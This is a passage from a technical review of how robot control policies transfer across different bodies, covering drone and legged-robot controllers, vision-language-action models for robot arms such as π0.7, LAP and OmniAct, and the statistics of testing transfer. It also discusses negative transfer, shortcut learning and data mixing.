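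Small delays caused more trouble than large differences in weight. Some of the drones bobbed slowly up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by making the velocity readings 10 to 30 milliseconds late. The policy estimates what kind of drone it is flying largely from how the velocity changes after a command, so late readings can make that estimate wrong. A sudden jump in the target path can have a similar effect, because the policy receives its position and speed relative to the target, and the jump resembles the movement of an impossibly powerful drone. The researchers included moving targets in the training to prevent this. A policy without memory can't misidentify its machine in this way, so delays deserve as careful a check as mass when someone installs an adaptive policy.

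The ten drones also varied much less in shape than in weight. All had four upright rotors in an X, the only layout in RAPTOR's training. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) trained policies for drones with tilted rotors in irregular positions. In simulations of 1,024 six-rotor drones, a policy that had to infer the drone's characteristics from its history completed the course on 38% of them. A policy that also received a description of the drone succeeded on 85%, and policies trained for a single drone succeeded on 98%. For four-rotor drones, the description raised success from 58% to 80%.

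The form of the description mattered too. The success rate was 54% when the description listed each rotor's raw position and angle, and 85% when it stated how each rotor's thrust would accelerate the drone. The comparison may understate what inference can do, because Konstantaropoulos and colleagues trained the policy directly by reinforcement learning, which hadn't worked for RAPTOR. Still, it suggests that engineers should give a policy whatever they already know about an unusual layout.

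Other projects have begun to use RAPTOR. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) describes a drone that follows spoken or written directions and uses RAPTOR for low-level control without retraining it for the drone's airframe. A development version of PX4, a widely used autopilot program, also includes RAPTOR, but PX4's documentation, *RAPTOR*, labels the module experimental and warns people to use it at their own risk.

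### A thousand walking robots

Walking robots vary more in shape than quadrotors do, and they can have different numbers of joints. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tests whether training a policy on more robot bodies improves its performance on bodies it has never controlled. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots, split about equally among humanoids, quadrupeds (four legs) and hexapods (six legs). The robots differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees in each leg and how far their joints could turn. The researchers used 817 for training and kept the rest for testing.

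As with RAPTOR, they trained an expert for each body and distilled the experts into one policy. But this policy receives a description of its body instead of having to infer it. The description includes properties of each joint, such as its position, axis and motor limits. The network combines the readings from all the joints into a summary of fixed size, then uses that summary and each joint's description to choose a command for that joint. The network can therefore control any number of joints.

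Performance on unseen bodies rose with the number of training bodies. Within one kind of robot, going from 5% of the training bodies to all of them could double the total reward. Quadrupeds and hexapods stopped improving at about 100 training bodies, while humanoids, which are less stable, were still improving at the largest number tested. Collecting more data from only 5% of the bodies soon stopped helping, so most of the gain came from variety. The benefit mostly stayed within one kind of robot. On a test set with all three kinds, the policy trained on all of them earned two to five times the reward of policies trained on one. Not every study of robot arms finds that a variety of training bodies helps.

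The final policy then controlled two real robots it had not trained on, although it had trained on robots with similar structures. The Unitree Go2, a quadruped, walked steadily on grass, gravel and cobblestones, and limped but stayed stable when the researchers restricted one of its rear knees. The Unitree H1, a humanoid, walked on rubber mats in a laboratory, but less well than the Go2. The study provides better evidence about shape than about weight, because the distribution of mass and the type of motor stayed the same within each class. He and Xu add that almost all of the testing was in simulation.

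Walking robots don't always need a description of their bodies. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy without one but gave it a memory of many seconds. In simulated trials on ten unseen robots, it covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal. A recurrent policy with the same training covered 37%, and a policy with a description but a short memory covered 78%. Five seconds of practice raised the average to 98%, and helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, which went from 87% to 96%. The long memory probably explains much of why inference worked so much better here than on the irregular drones. A walking robot can also recover from a few clumsy steps more easily than a drone can recover from a wrong guess about its rotors.

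### When the description is out of date

A description of a robot's body can be wrong, because robots pick up loads and suffer damage. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) gave their policy such a description and used a second network to update parts of it from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. This network estimates the mass of the trunk and the properties of each joint, including how far the joint can turn.

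The researchers tested the method on a real Go2 weighing 15.7 kg. They either restricted the joints of its front right leg or strapped battery packs to its back, and ran ten trials for each condition. The comparison policy still used the description of a standard Go2.

| Change to the robot | Successes in 10 trials with the standard description | Successes with the updated description |
|---|---|---|
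| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 kg payload | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg payload | 0 | 5 |

With an extra 2.5 kg, about a sixth of its own weight, the robot failed seven times out of ten when its policy used an outdated description that left out the load. Updating the description helped in every condition, but the robot still failed half the trials with a 5 kg payload, even though the simulated training had included payloads of up to 7 kg. The trials covered at most 2.4 metres and involved only one type of robot.

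### Why flight and walking suit this kind of transfer

Simulating experience for these machines takes very little compute. A few equations describe a drone's flight well, and the simulator that Konstantaropoulos and colleagues built runs more than a billion steps a second on a laptop's graphics chip. The walking study used over two trillion simulation steps. Real robots could never supply that much practice, especially if they fell every time the policy made a mistake.

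Each policy also has one narrow task, such as reaching a point in the air or walking at a set speed, so its reward is easy to write. RAPTOR's reward mainly penalizes distance from the target, facing the wrong way, jerky commands and crashes. These tasks involve no ambiguous instructions. A drone in normal flight also touches nothing, whereas a robot that handles objects needs a simulator that gets friction and contact right for every object it meets.

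Walking and flight policies get feedback quickly. Walking policies typically issue 50 commands a second, and Zhang and colleagues' drone policy issues 500. Each command moves the whole machine, so the policy learns something about the machine's dynamics almost immediately and can correct an error before it grows.

The training ranges cover most of the machines that people want to control. Eschmann and colleagues estimate that theirs include well over half of the quadrotors in use. This makes "zero-shot" transfer less surprising than it sounds, because a real drone within those ranges may differ little from one of the thousand simulated ones. A buyer should ask for the ranges and check whether the new machine falls within them, including its delays and rotor layout.

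A machine outside the ranges may still behave like one inside them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a weakening motor affects a drone much as a payload hanging beneath that motor does, so a policy trained with payloads is partly prepared for motor faults. In simulation, success fell from 66% to 49% when they pushed the drones with random forces, and to 38% when a motor partly failed. The cautious policy succeeded in only 5% and 1% of those trials, respectively.

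### The first second on a heavy machine

An adaptive policy has to act before it has learned anything about its machine, so its first commands depend on what was typical in training and may be badly wrong. RAPTOR usually recovers quickly. In one test, the researchers switched it on while a drone was flying at 4.5 metres a second, and it brought the drone under control. But they published no comparable test on a machine heavy enough to injure someone badly.

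If a policy's mistake makes a drone lose all lift for one second, the drone falls 4.9 metres and gains about 48 joules of energy per kilogram, ignoring air resistance. That is 1.5 joules for a 32 g drone, 115 joules for a 2.4 kg drone and 1,200 joules for a 25 kg delivery drone. Only the smallest of the three is likely to survive the impact after the same mistake.

Larger walking machines topple more slowly, which gives a policy more time to adapt. A machine twice as big in every direction takes about 1.4 times as long to fall over, but it is heavier and falls further, so it lands with 16 times the energy. LocoFormer's ability to learn from early falls is therefore most useful on robots that can fall without causing serious damage.

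He and Xu consider caution worth its drawbacks when the target machine is unknown and failure is expensive. But in the drone tests by Zhang and colleagues, the cautious policy crashed or flew out of bounds far more often than the adaptive one, because it had to suit so many different drones that no single way of flying was safe for all of them. Caution works better over a narrow range of machines. The owner of a heavy machine can usually narrow the range a good deal by weighing the machine, measuring its motors and delays, and giving the policy those figures before its first command. The policy then needs to infer only what changes in use, such as the payload and wear. Engineers can first test how well it does this with the machine on a tether, or with a conventional controller ready to take over.

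## Carrying handling skills to an unfamiliar robot arm

Policies for handling objects learn mostly from demonstrations, because contact is hard to simulate and "fold the shirt" is hard to write as a reward. A person operates a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each recording shows how to do a task with one arm. To work on another arm, a policy has to separate what the task requires from how the first arm moves, and the usual way of training a vision-language-action model (VLA) does little to encourage this.

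### How a VLA learns from recordings

Ai and colleagues built π0.7 on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, a vision-language model that could already answer questions about pictures. At each moment in a recording, the network receives recent camera images and joint positions, along with a context such as an instruction to pick up a peeler. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded commands more probable:

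$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

Here $o$ stands for the observations, $C_t$ for the context and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the next $H$ commands. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all recordings. π0.7 carries out only the first 15 or 25 of its 50 predicted commands, then predicts again from new images.

Language models produce text one symbol at a time, which would be too slow for controlling motors. π0.7 therefore has a second, smaller network called the action expert, which reads the internal activity of the large network and produces all 50 commands together. It learns by a method called flow matching. The training software takes a recorded command $y$ and a random number $\varepsilon$, and mixes them in a proportion $s$ between 0 and 1:

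$$x_s = (1-s)\,\varepsilon + s\,y$$

The action expert receives the mixture and learns to output $y-\varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the command. Suppose the recorded command turns a joint by 0.1 radians, the noise is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.4 and the correct output is −0.4. Adding the remaining three-quarters of that output to the mixture gives 0.1, the recorded command. In use, the action expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions, which π0.7 does in five steps. Different noise can lead to different commands, which helps when some demonstrators went left around an obstacle and others went right, because the average of the two would steer the arm into it.

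Learning motor commands can damage the knowledge that the vision-language model started with. In π0.7, this model learns from the commands translated into discrete symbols, which have no meaning in ordinary language. The action expert learns from the same commands, but its errors don't change the vision-language model.

All of this trains the policy to imitate the arms in its data, so it can do well in training by learning behaviors that work only on those arms.

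### Pooling recordings from many arms

The most direct way to share a VLA is to train it on recordings from many robots at once. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot and trained the RT-1 model on part of the pool, naming the result RT-1-X. Each test used one laboratory's robot and tasks. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's original method in four of the five tests where there was little data. Where there was a lot of data, it did not beat an RT-1 trained only on that robot. RT-2-X, a much larger model, did about as well as that single-robot RT-1 or better, so RT-1-X may have been too small to learn from so many robots. Every robot tested had contributed to the pool, so these results don't show how well either model would work on a new arm.

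A pooled policy also needs a common action interface, which could use joint angles or gripper commands. Ai and colleagues tried both formats with π0.7's predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6, on six tasks for which the target robot had no data, and found no substantial difference. Gripper commands seem better suited to transfer, because "ten centimetres forward" describes the same movement on any arm, but a common interface helps only if the policy chooses the right movement. The policy has to make that choice using images of an unfamiliar arm, often with an unfamiliar gripper and camera angle.

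### π0.7 as the robots become less alike

π0.7 also relies on pooled data, which includes clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts by earlier models and videos of people. Imitating all of it equally would blend good technique with bad, so people rated the quality of robot recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The training labels also include each recording's speed and type of command. In use, the prompt asks for a quality of 5, a fast pace and no mistakes.

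The prompt can also include images of what the robot's cameras should see when the next step is complete. A separate model, pretrained on images and videos from the web, generates these images and updates them at least every four seconds. When there is no data from that robot for a task, the images can still show a sensible grasp with its gripper. Some of the transfer then happens in the image model, before the policy outputs a command.

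The table lists the transfer tests in order of increasing difference between the robots, with the folding tests last. In each case, the tested robot had no data for the task.

| Task | Robots with data for the task | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types, with one arm or two | Light two-armed station | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack, nesting food containers | UR5e pair | Light two-armed station | π0.5 did badly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
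| Putting shirts in a paper bag | Light two-armed station | Single UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| Folding towels and shirts | Mostly the light two-armed station | UR5e pair | π0.7 succeeded, and did better still with generated pictures |

The tasks change along with the robots, so the table can't separate the effect of a less similar robot from the effect of a harder task. π0.7 also differs from π0.5 in its data, network and prompts, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

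The bagging test is still good evidence that the model can do more than repeat the source robot's movements. On the light station, human operators used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. The UR5e setup had only one arm, but it was tall enough to put the shirt in from above, and π0.7 did this.

### Ten operators and the same shirt

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 at shirt folding with ten of their own operators, all in the company's top 2% for experience. The operators had spent an average of 375 hours remotely controlling the company's various robots. Like π0.7, they had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair, though they may have used it for other tasks.

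Each operator made three attempts without practice, starting with the shirt flat on the table. An attempt earned one point for each of the three folds and up to three more for the quality of the final result, and only a score of six counted as a success. The operators averaged 90.9% task progress and an 80.6% success rate, while π0.7, with generated pictures in its prompt, averaged 85.6% task progress and an 80% success rate.

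π0.7 and the operators had almost identical success rates, but the model's failures seem to have come earlier or been more serious. If task progress is the average share of the six points earned, each success contributes full points and the failures contribute the rest. For π0.7, the 20% of attempts that failed contributed 5.6 percentage points, so an average failure earned about 28% of the six points. By the same calculation, an average failure by an operator earned about 53%.

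Thirty human attempts are also too few to show that the model and the operators are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the operators' success rate runs from about 63% to 91%, so the model could be noticeably better or worse.

The model is compared with people operating a heavy arm remotely who had never used it for this task. Someone folding the shirt by hand would do far better, and the operators would presumably improve with practice. But these operators would otherwise have recorded the first demonstrations, so a model that doesn't need those demonstrations could save a company a lot of work on industrial arms, which are harder to operate precisely than light ones.

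### Describing movements in words

π0.7 had at least trained on the UR5e arms. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, wanted a VLA that could control arms it had no data from at all. They replaced the meaningless symbols in the large network's training with ordinary words. Software converts each short stretch of a recording into the gripper's overall movement, such as "move forward 5 cm". The vision-language model can already interpret such phrases, so learning to produce them should disturb its knowledge less. Half the descriptions take the robot's base as their point of reference and the other half the gripper. The words are needed only in training. In use, an action expert issues the commands directly, 25 times a second.

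The researchers tested the policy on three unseen setups: a Kinova arm, a YAM arm, and a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera. The Franka is a weaker test of a new body because the training data included the same arm with a different gripper and camera position. On each arm, the policy attempted two simple tasks, such as putting an object in a container or pouring from a bowl, 20 times each. It succeeded more than half the time on average, about twice as often as the best policy they trained on the same data without the words. The published VLAs they tried, including π0.5, failed completely on the unseen arms.

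Since the rival policies had the same architecture and data, describing actions in words rather than symbols probably explains much of the gain. LAP is based on the assumption that a skill can be reduced to the gripper's movements, which the descriptions round to whole centimetres. This suits picking and pouring better than finding a USB port by touch.

The result may also depend on how the arm is set up. Fan and colleagues report that LAP succeeded about 30% of the time on the YAM arm. When they later ran the released model on an OpenYAM, a close relative with a fine-tip gripper, it failed in all 20 trials, mostly because it struggled to pick up the object. A policy with a true success rate of 30% would fail 20 times in a row less than once in a thousand runs, so something in the new setup, such as the gripper or the cameras, probably made the task harder.

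### Giving every arm the same hand

*RDT2* (2026) describes a policy trained largely on data from people using a hand-held gripper. They recorded more than 10,000 hours of household tasks, in many more places than a laboratory robot could visit. If a robot arm has the same gripper and wrist camera, its camera images look much like those in the recordings, with most of the arm out of view.

The robot's body is therefore only partly new, as Zha and colleagues point out. The method also assumes that a robot arm can follow a path that was comfortable for a human arm, at a similar speed. These conditions may be acceptable to someone who can choose the gripper, but the method is less useful to someone whose robot arm needs a special tool.

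Within those limits, the tests were demanding because the robot, scene, object and instruction were all new. The researchers ran up to 1,000 trials, so the results depend much less on luck than those of a typical 20-trial test. On harder tasks that require dexterity, quick reactions or many steps, they compared RDT2 with other VLAs after fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues tried a similar approach on simulated arms with many unfamiliar grippers. A policy with only a wrist camera succeeded in 21.1% of trials. Adding outside cameras raised this to 57.9%, so seeing the whole scene helps a great deal when the gripper is unfamiliar.

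### Mapping the joints

OmniAct, which Fan and colleagues presented in November 2026, receives a map of the arm's joints as seen from each camera, so it can relate an elbow to the cupboard beside it. It predicts movements for both the joints and the gripper. Calculating where the joints are requires an accurate geometric model of the arm and the exact location of every camera. RDT2 relies on matching hardware instead.

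The policy needs experience with many kinds of arm to learn what the map implies for movement. Fan and colleagues generated random arm designs in simulation, varying the lengths, masses, joint limits and motors. The arm collided with itself in 84.4% of the designs, and 97.5% of the rest failed a test of whether they could reach typical grasps. An automatic planner then produced demonstrations of picking, placing, opening and closing for the arms that passed. The final dataset has 1.03 million successful demonstrations from 800,196 arms, or about 1.3 per arm.

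In 2,000 simulated trials with unseen arms and scenes, OmniAct succeeded 63.0% of the time. The next-best result, 57.9%, came from the policy with outside cameras, which had trained on the same simulated demonstrations but without the map. π0.5 reached 17.8%. Most of OmniAct's lead over π0.5 therefore reflects the training data, and the map added about five points. OmniAct also beat the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, 64.7% to 41.1%, on the task types both attempted, although newer language models now hold the top two places in the ranking that Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes.

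Training on half the arms lowered OmniAct's success by 6.5 points, and training on an eighth of them lowered it by 26.8. Fewer arms also meant fewer demonstrations, so these results don't establish that the variety of arms was responsible.

Fan and colleagues then ran OmniAct on two real arms without further training. On a Franka, which OmniAct had never controlled, it succeeded in 14 of 20 pick-and-place trials. MolmoAct2, a VLA with a version trained for that robot, did equally well. On the OpenYAM, OmniAct succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and a version of MolmoAct2 trained on YAM arms succeeded in 7, though the fine-tip gripper was new to MolmoAct2 as well.

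The OpenYAM result looks like a clear win, but 20 trials leave a lot of room for luck. Suppose that the two policies were equally good and their 20 successes fell at random among the 40 trials. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the real one:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=13}^{20} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{20-k}}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

The sum covers every case in which OmniAct gets 13 or more of the successes, and the factor of two adds the cases in which MolmoAct2 gets that many. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in nine, and researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty. With the same success rates in 40 trials each, $p$ would fall below 0.02. Each policy faced the same 20 arrangements of objects, so comparing the policies on each arrangement might be more sensitive, but that requires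 the individual results.

The evidence for the map is stronger. The policy with outside cameras but no map succeeded in 11 of 20 trials on the Franka but in none on the OpenYAM, where OmniAct succeeded in 13 of 20 ($p$ of about 0.00001). The OpenYAM is unusual compared with the training data, with a shorter reach than nearly 99% of the generated arms. Fan and colleagues suggest that varied training is enough for arms similar to those in the data, and that the map matters most for arms at the edge of that range. This is plausible, but it relies on a single real arm.

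OmniAct also adapted its grasp to the arm. When an object lay near the limit of the Lite6's short reach, the policy approached from the side, with the gripper tilted only about 20 degrees from the table. On the OpenYAM, which could easily reach the same distance, it grasped from above.

### Dream-1 and the limits of gripper commands

Dream Labs released Dream-1, a world action model, in October 2026. These models predict both the robot's actions and how its camera images will change, which allows them to learn about movement from video. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes Dream-1's forerunner, DreamZero, which could adapt to a new robot after 30 minutes of recorded play with it and then do tasks that weren't in those recordings.

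Dream-1 is meant to work without even the 30 minutes. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports that it controlled 27 unseen robots in simulation and a range of real ones, including the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot. The company chose which simulated runs to publish, up to five for each robot, so they show that Dream-1 can control these robots but not how reliably.

吕 (2026), in the Yicai article *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, reports an average task score of 59% in the company's evaluation and cautions that this is not a success rate for real homes or factories. Dream-1 works mainly with two-armed robots that have parallel-jaw grippers. It doesn't cover walking, driving around, multi-fingered hands or whole-body control. Because it outputs gripper poses without planning the path of the whole arm, it may fail near obstacles, at joint limits, or on an arm that moves very differently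 from those in its data.

LAP and RDT2 have some of the same weakness, since their training describes only how the gripper should move, and other software controls the rest of the arm. They differ from Dream-1 mainly in which hardware has to stay the same. RDT2 needs a matching gripper and wrist camera, while Dream-1 allows both to vary but needs two arms and cameras on the head and wrists. LAP has the fewest hardware requirements, though Zha and colleagues tested it only on single arms. OmniAct can use its joint map to account for the whole arm, provided someone has measured the arm and cameras accurately.

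### Where the target arm still needs its own data

A robot that is already in the training data no longer always needs demonstrations to do a new task, even one as fiddly as folding a shirt, but it is less reliable without them. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its data, but 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. Demonstrations on the target robot may therefore be worth collecting even when the policy can do the task without them.

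When a policy controls an arm it was never trained on, the better results come from short tasks, such as picking, placing, pouring and opening, done with two-fingered grippers. Success rates of 50–65% are impressive for research, but most workplaces would need much higher rates. The arm's owner can make success more likely by fitting a gripper the policy was trained with or by giving the policy an accurate map of the arm's joints.

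More precise jobs still need data from the target robot. Zha and colleagues fine-tuned LAP to hang a roll of tape on a rack with the YAM arm. After 20 demonstrations, it reached about 50% task progress, while the other policies needed about 50 demonstrations to get as far. The team has not yet tested LAP on tasks that need extreme precision or very fast reactions. Dream Labs sells fine-tuning, based on a small number of demonstrations, to customers whose robots need it.

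A policy can also fail abruptly on an arm its developers didn't prepare it for. In the trials by Fan and colleagues, on the Franka, π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, DreamZero in 15 and a policy called MolmoBot in 8. On the OpenYAM, all three failed or behaved unsafely in every attempt. The first run on a new arm should therefore be slow, with people out of the arm's reach and someone ready to cut the power, however well the policy performed on the old one.

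## Testing whether transfer took place

A policy can work well on a new arm even if the data from other robots contributed nothing. It may have learned all it needed from demonstrations on the new arm, and it might have done better with those alone. Its success rate can't show whether the other robots' data helped, so a test of transfer has to compare a policy trained with that data to one trained without it.

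### A success rate that hides a loss

Suppose a company records 50 demonstrations of packing a box with its new arm. Its engineers train one policy on data from twenty other robots and then on the 50 demonstrations. They train a second policy, with the same type of network, on the 50 demonstrations alone. The pretrained policy packs the box in 80% of trials and the other one in 85%. A report that gave only the 80% would read like a success, but the other robots' data cost the company five percentage points:

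$$\text{transfer gain} = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}} = 80 - 85 = -5$$

Here $S$ is the success rate on the target robot, with and without the data from other robots. He and Xu count a loss like this as negative transfer only if both policies had the same target budget, including engineers' time. If the engineers had spent a week tuning the pretrained policy and an afternoon tuning the other, the policy without pretraining might have reached only 70%, and the pretrained policy's 80% would have looked like a gain of ten points. He and Xu cite a re-evaluation of pretrained vision networks in which well-tuned policies without pretraining did as well or better on most benchmarks.

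Whether pretraining helps can also depend on the amount of target data. With only 10 demonstrations, the pretrained policy in the example might succeed 60% of the time and the policy without pretraining 35%. Pretraining would then help when data was scarce but hurt when there was more. For this reason, He and Xu recommend a small pilot that trains both policies on several feasible amounts of target data.

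It takes many trials to establish a difference of five points. With 100 trials per policy, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from 15.5 points worse to 5.5 points better. The engineers would need about 900 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference.

A zero-shot claim involves no training data from the target robot, so there is no policy trained only on that robot to compare with. Researchers can instead remove the feature that supposedly makes transfer possible and keep everything else the same, as OmniAct did with its joint map.

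### When other robots' data makes a policy worse

In February 2026, Abe, Osa and colleagues made this comparison for 16 simulated walking robots in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*. Nine of the robots had four legs, six had two and one had six. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from recorded movements and the rewards they earned, without new practice. Because the rewards indicate which movements are worth copying, the policy can learn from clumsy recordings as well as good ones.

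Each robot had a million recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate policy on each robot's recordings, then a single policy on all of them. They did this once with expert recordings and once with a set in which 70% of the recordings were poor ones from early in training. The table gives the rewards for three of the robots and the average for all 16.

| Robot | Expert data, alone | Expert data, pooled | 70% poor data, alone | 70% poor data, pooled |
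|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 54.06 | 53.43 | 54.47 | 6.00 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 79.06 | 78.81 | 78.93 | 0.86 |
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.50 | 53.54 | 13.76 | 52.39 |
| Average of all 16 | 63.30 | 63.35 | 39.42 | 37.57 |

Pooling expert data did almost no harm. When the data was mostly poor, pooling greatly improved the Go2's performance but made both humanoids perform much worse. The average fell by less than two points, so it is a very poor guide to how pooling affects an individual robot such as the H1.

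Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicts between the robots during training. Each robot's data implies a particular change to the network's parameters, called a gradient. For robots $i$ and $j$ with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the researchers measured

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

which is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. When $C$ is negative, a change that improves the policy on one robot tends to make it worse on the other. Conflicts became more common with more poor data and more kinds of robot. The researchers reduced them by sorting the robots into groups with similar bodies and updating the policy for one group at a time, which improved performance by up to 39.8%.

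That improvement supports their explanation, but the conflicts don't fully predict which robots perform worse with pooling. A four-legged robot called ANYmal B had the lowest average $C$ of all 16, yet pooling hardly affected it.

### Recognizing the dataset instead of following the instruction

Pooling datasets can lead to shortcut learning even when every demonstration is good. The policy then relies on something that accompanied the right action in training but has nothing to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment data. When told in a simulated test to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can. The two tasks came from different datasets in the pool, and the policies apparently relied on how the scene looked instead of on the instruction.

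Xing and colleagues calculate how much an irrelevant feature, such as the camera angle, gives away about the task. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera angles, the normalized mutual information is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C_{\text{div}} + 4}$$

where $C_{\text{div}}$ is the total variety of tasks and camera angles within the datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one camera angle, $C_{\text{div}}$ is zero and $\bar{I}$ is 1, so the camera angle reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, $C_{\text{div}}$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to a third. It can fall further if the datasets overlap.

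Pooled robot datasets are prone to this problem because separate laboratories collect the data. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports that a classifier always identified which of five Open X-Embodiment robots an image came from, even after researchers shrank the image to eight by eight pixels. He and Xu would treat such a result only as a warning, because nobody has shown that it predicts failure.

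Xing and colleagues also produced a shortcut on a real Piper arm. They fine-tuned π0, an early predecessor of π0.7, on demonstrations of one object filmed from one camera and a second object from another. When they swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong instruction. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, removed the shortcut and raised success to 75%.

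The third object added data as well as a link between the two datasets, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. But the researchers also raised success to 55% without new demonstrations, by using software to generate views of each scene from the other camera's position. This result is better evidence that the link itself matters.

More variety can even create a shortcut. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, and success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero. Different robots would presumably cause the same problem if each robot in a dataset did only its own tasks, although the experiments varied cameras, not robots.

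### Choosing and pairing the data

How often training draws on each dataset can matter as much as which datasets are in the pool. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, developed a way to set these proportions automatically. They first train a reference policy on all the data, then use a second policy to find the proportions $\alpha_i$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i \left[ L_i(\pi_\theta) - L_i(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \right]$$

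$L_i$ measures how badly a policy predicts the commands in dataset $i$. Training gives more weight to datasets that the second policy still predicts worse than the reference policy does. If a dataset is so erratic that neither policy can predict it, the difference in $L_i$ is small and the dataset gets little weight.

Hejna and colleagues applied the method to 11 Open X-Embodiment datasets. It cut the share of one dataset, which a Kuka robot had collected largely by itself, from 24.9% to 12.1%, and raised the share of another, Toto, from 3.4% to 16.3%. The researchers then trained new policies with these proportions, adding a few demonstrations from their own WidowX and Franka arms. These policies did 38% better on average than policies that weighted each dataset by its size, and 32% better than policies with proportions chosen by experts.

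The proportions mattered more when the researchers kept only a quarter of the data. The success rate was then 82.5% with Re-Mix, 52.5% with the experts' proportions and 37.5% with weighting by size. Each average comes from only 40 trials, but the gaps are large. When the researchers used all of a dataset from a single type of robot, Re-Mix made no notable difference. They also warn that it favours datasets with unusual patterns of movement, such as Toto, which isn't always desirable. Disappointing results from pooling may therefore be due to the mixture, and changing the proportions takes less work than collecting more data.

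Changes of body may call for a different kind of data. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) compared ways to use a fixed budget of 50 demonstrations per robot and task. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations from the target robot and an equal share of data from other robots. They compared the result with a policy trained only on the target robot's 50 demonstrations, and with one whose extra demonstrations also came from the target robot. The second comparison shows how much the same effort could have helped if it had gone into collecting more data on the target robot.

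A data analogy is a pair of demonstrations in which two robots do the same task in the same scene. In the closest pairs, the grippers also follow similar paths. The researchers matched these paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of one recording to fit the other.

In simulation, more variety in camera angles and appearance raised success steadily, by an average of 17%. More variety in arms and grippers had almost no effect, raising success from 42% to 44%. Pairing the demonstrations raised success by an average of 23% when the robot's body changed. Varied images can teach a policy to ignore the camera angle, but only paired demonstrations show which command on one arm corresponds to which command on another.

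Yang and colleagues then tested the idea on real WidowX, Franka and Piper arms. Replacing part of the Open X-Embodiment data with paired demonstrations raised success by an average of 22.5% according to the paper's abstract, or 25% according to its main text. The policies processed the same number of examples from other robots either way, so the gain came from the composition of the data. Policies trained only on an existing dataset never succeeded on a different robot at two of its tasks, putting a strawberry in a pot and stacking blocks. With paired demonstrations added, success rates reached up to 75% and 65%, respectively.

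The study used one underlying model, and all its real-world tests took place in two buildings, but its advice is still practical. Someone preparing a new arm could have it repeat tasks in the same scene where another robot has already demonstrated them, before paying for data from more robots.

### Variety of bodies or more data?

Adding robots to a training set usually adds data too, so an apparent benefit from variety may come from the extra data. A July 2026 preprint, *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies*, describes experiments that separate the two effects. Small policies learned from demonstrations on one to six robots, then from 20 demonstrations on a robot outside that set. When each additional robot also added demonstrations, success on a Panda arm rose from 57% to 94%.

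The benefit disappeared when the total was held at 60 demonstrations, so that six robots supplied ten each. Going from one robot to six changed average success on seven new robots by −2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to +3.4). A further experiment with totals of 30, 60 and 120 demonstrations gave changes of −1.0, −2.4 and −6.3 points. None of these changes differs clearly from zero, and none favours using more robots.

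The embodiment scaling study of walking robots found a large benefit from training on a greater variety of bodies but, as the preprint notes, did not hold the total amount of data fixed. More data alone can't easily explain the benefit, though, because adding data from only a few bodies soon stopped helping.

Both findings may be correct for the amounts of data involved. With ten demonstrations per robot, a policy may not learn to control any of them well, so fifty more from the same robot could help more than ten from each of five others. In simulation, where practice is almost unlimited, a policy can learn nearly everything useful about a body, and then only new bodies add much. The gaps between body types may also matter, since they are large with six robots and much smaller with the scaling study's hundreds of bodies. An experiment that divided a large, fixed amount of data among ten,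 a hundred and a thousand bodies would help decide between these explanations.

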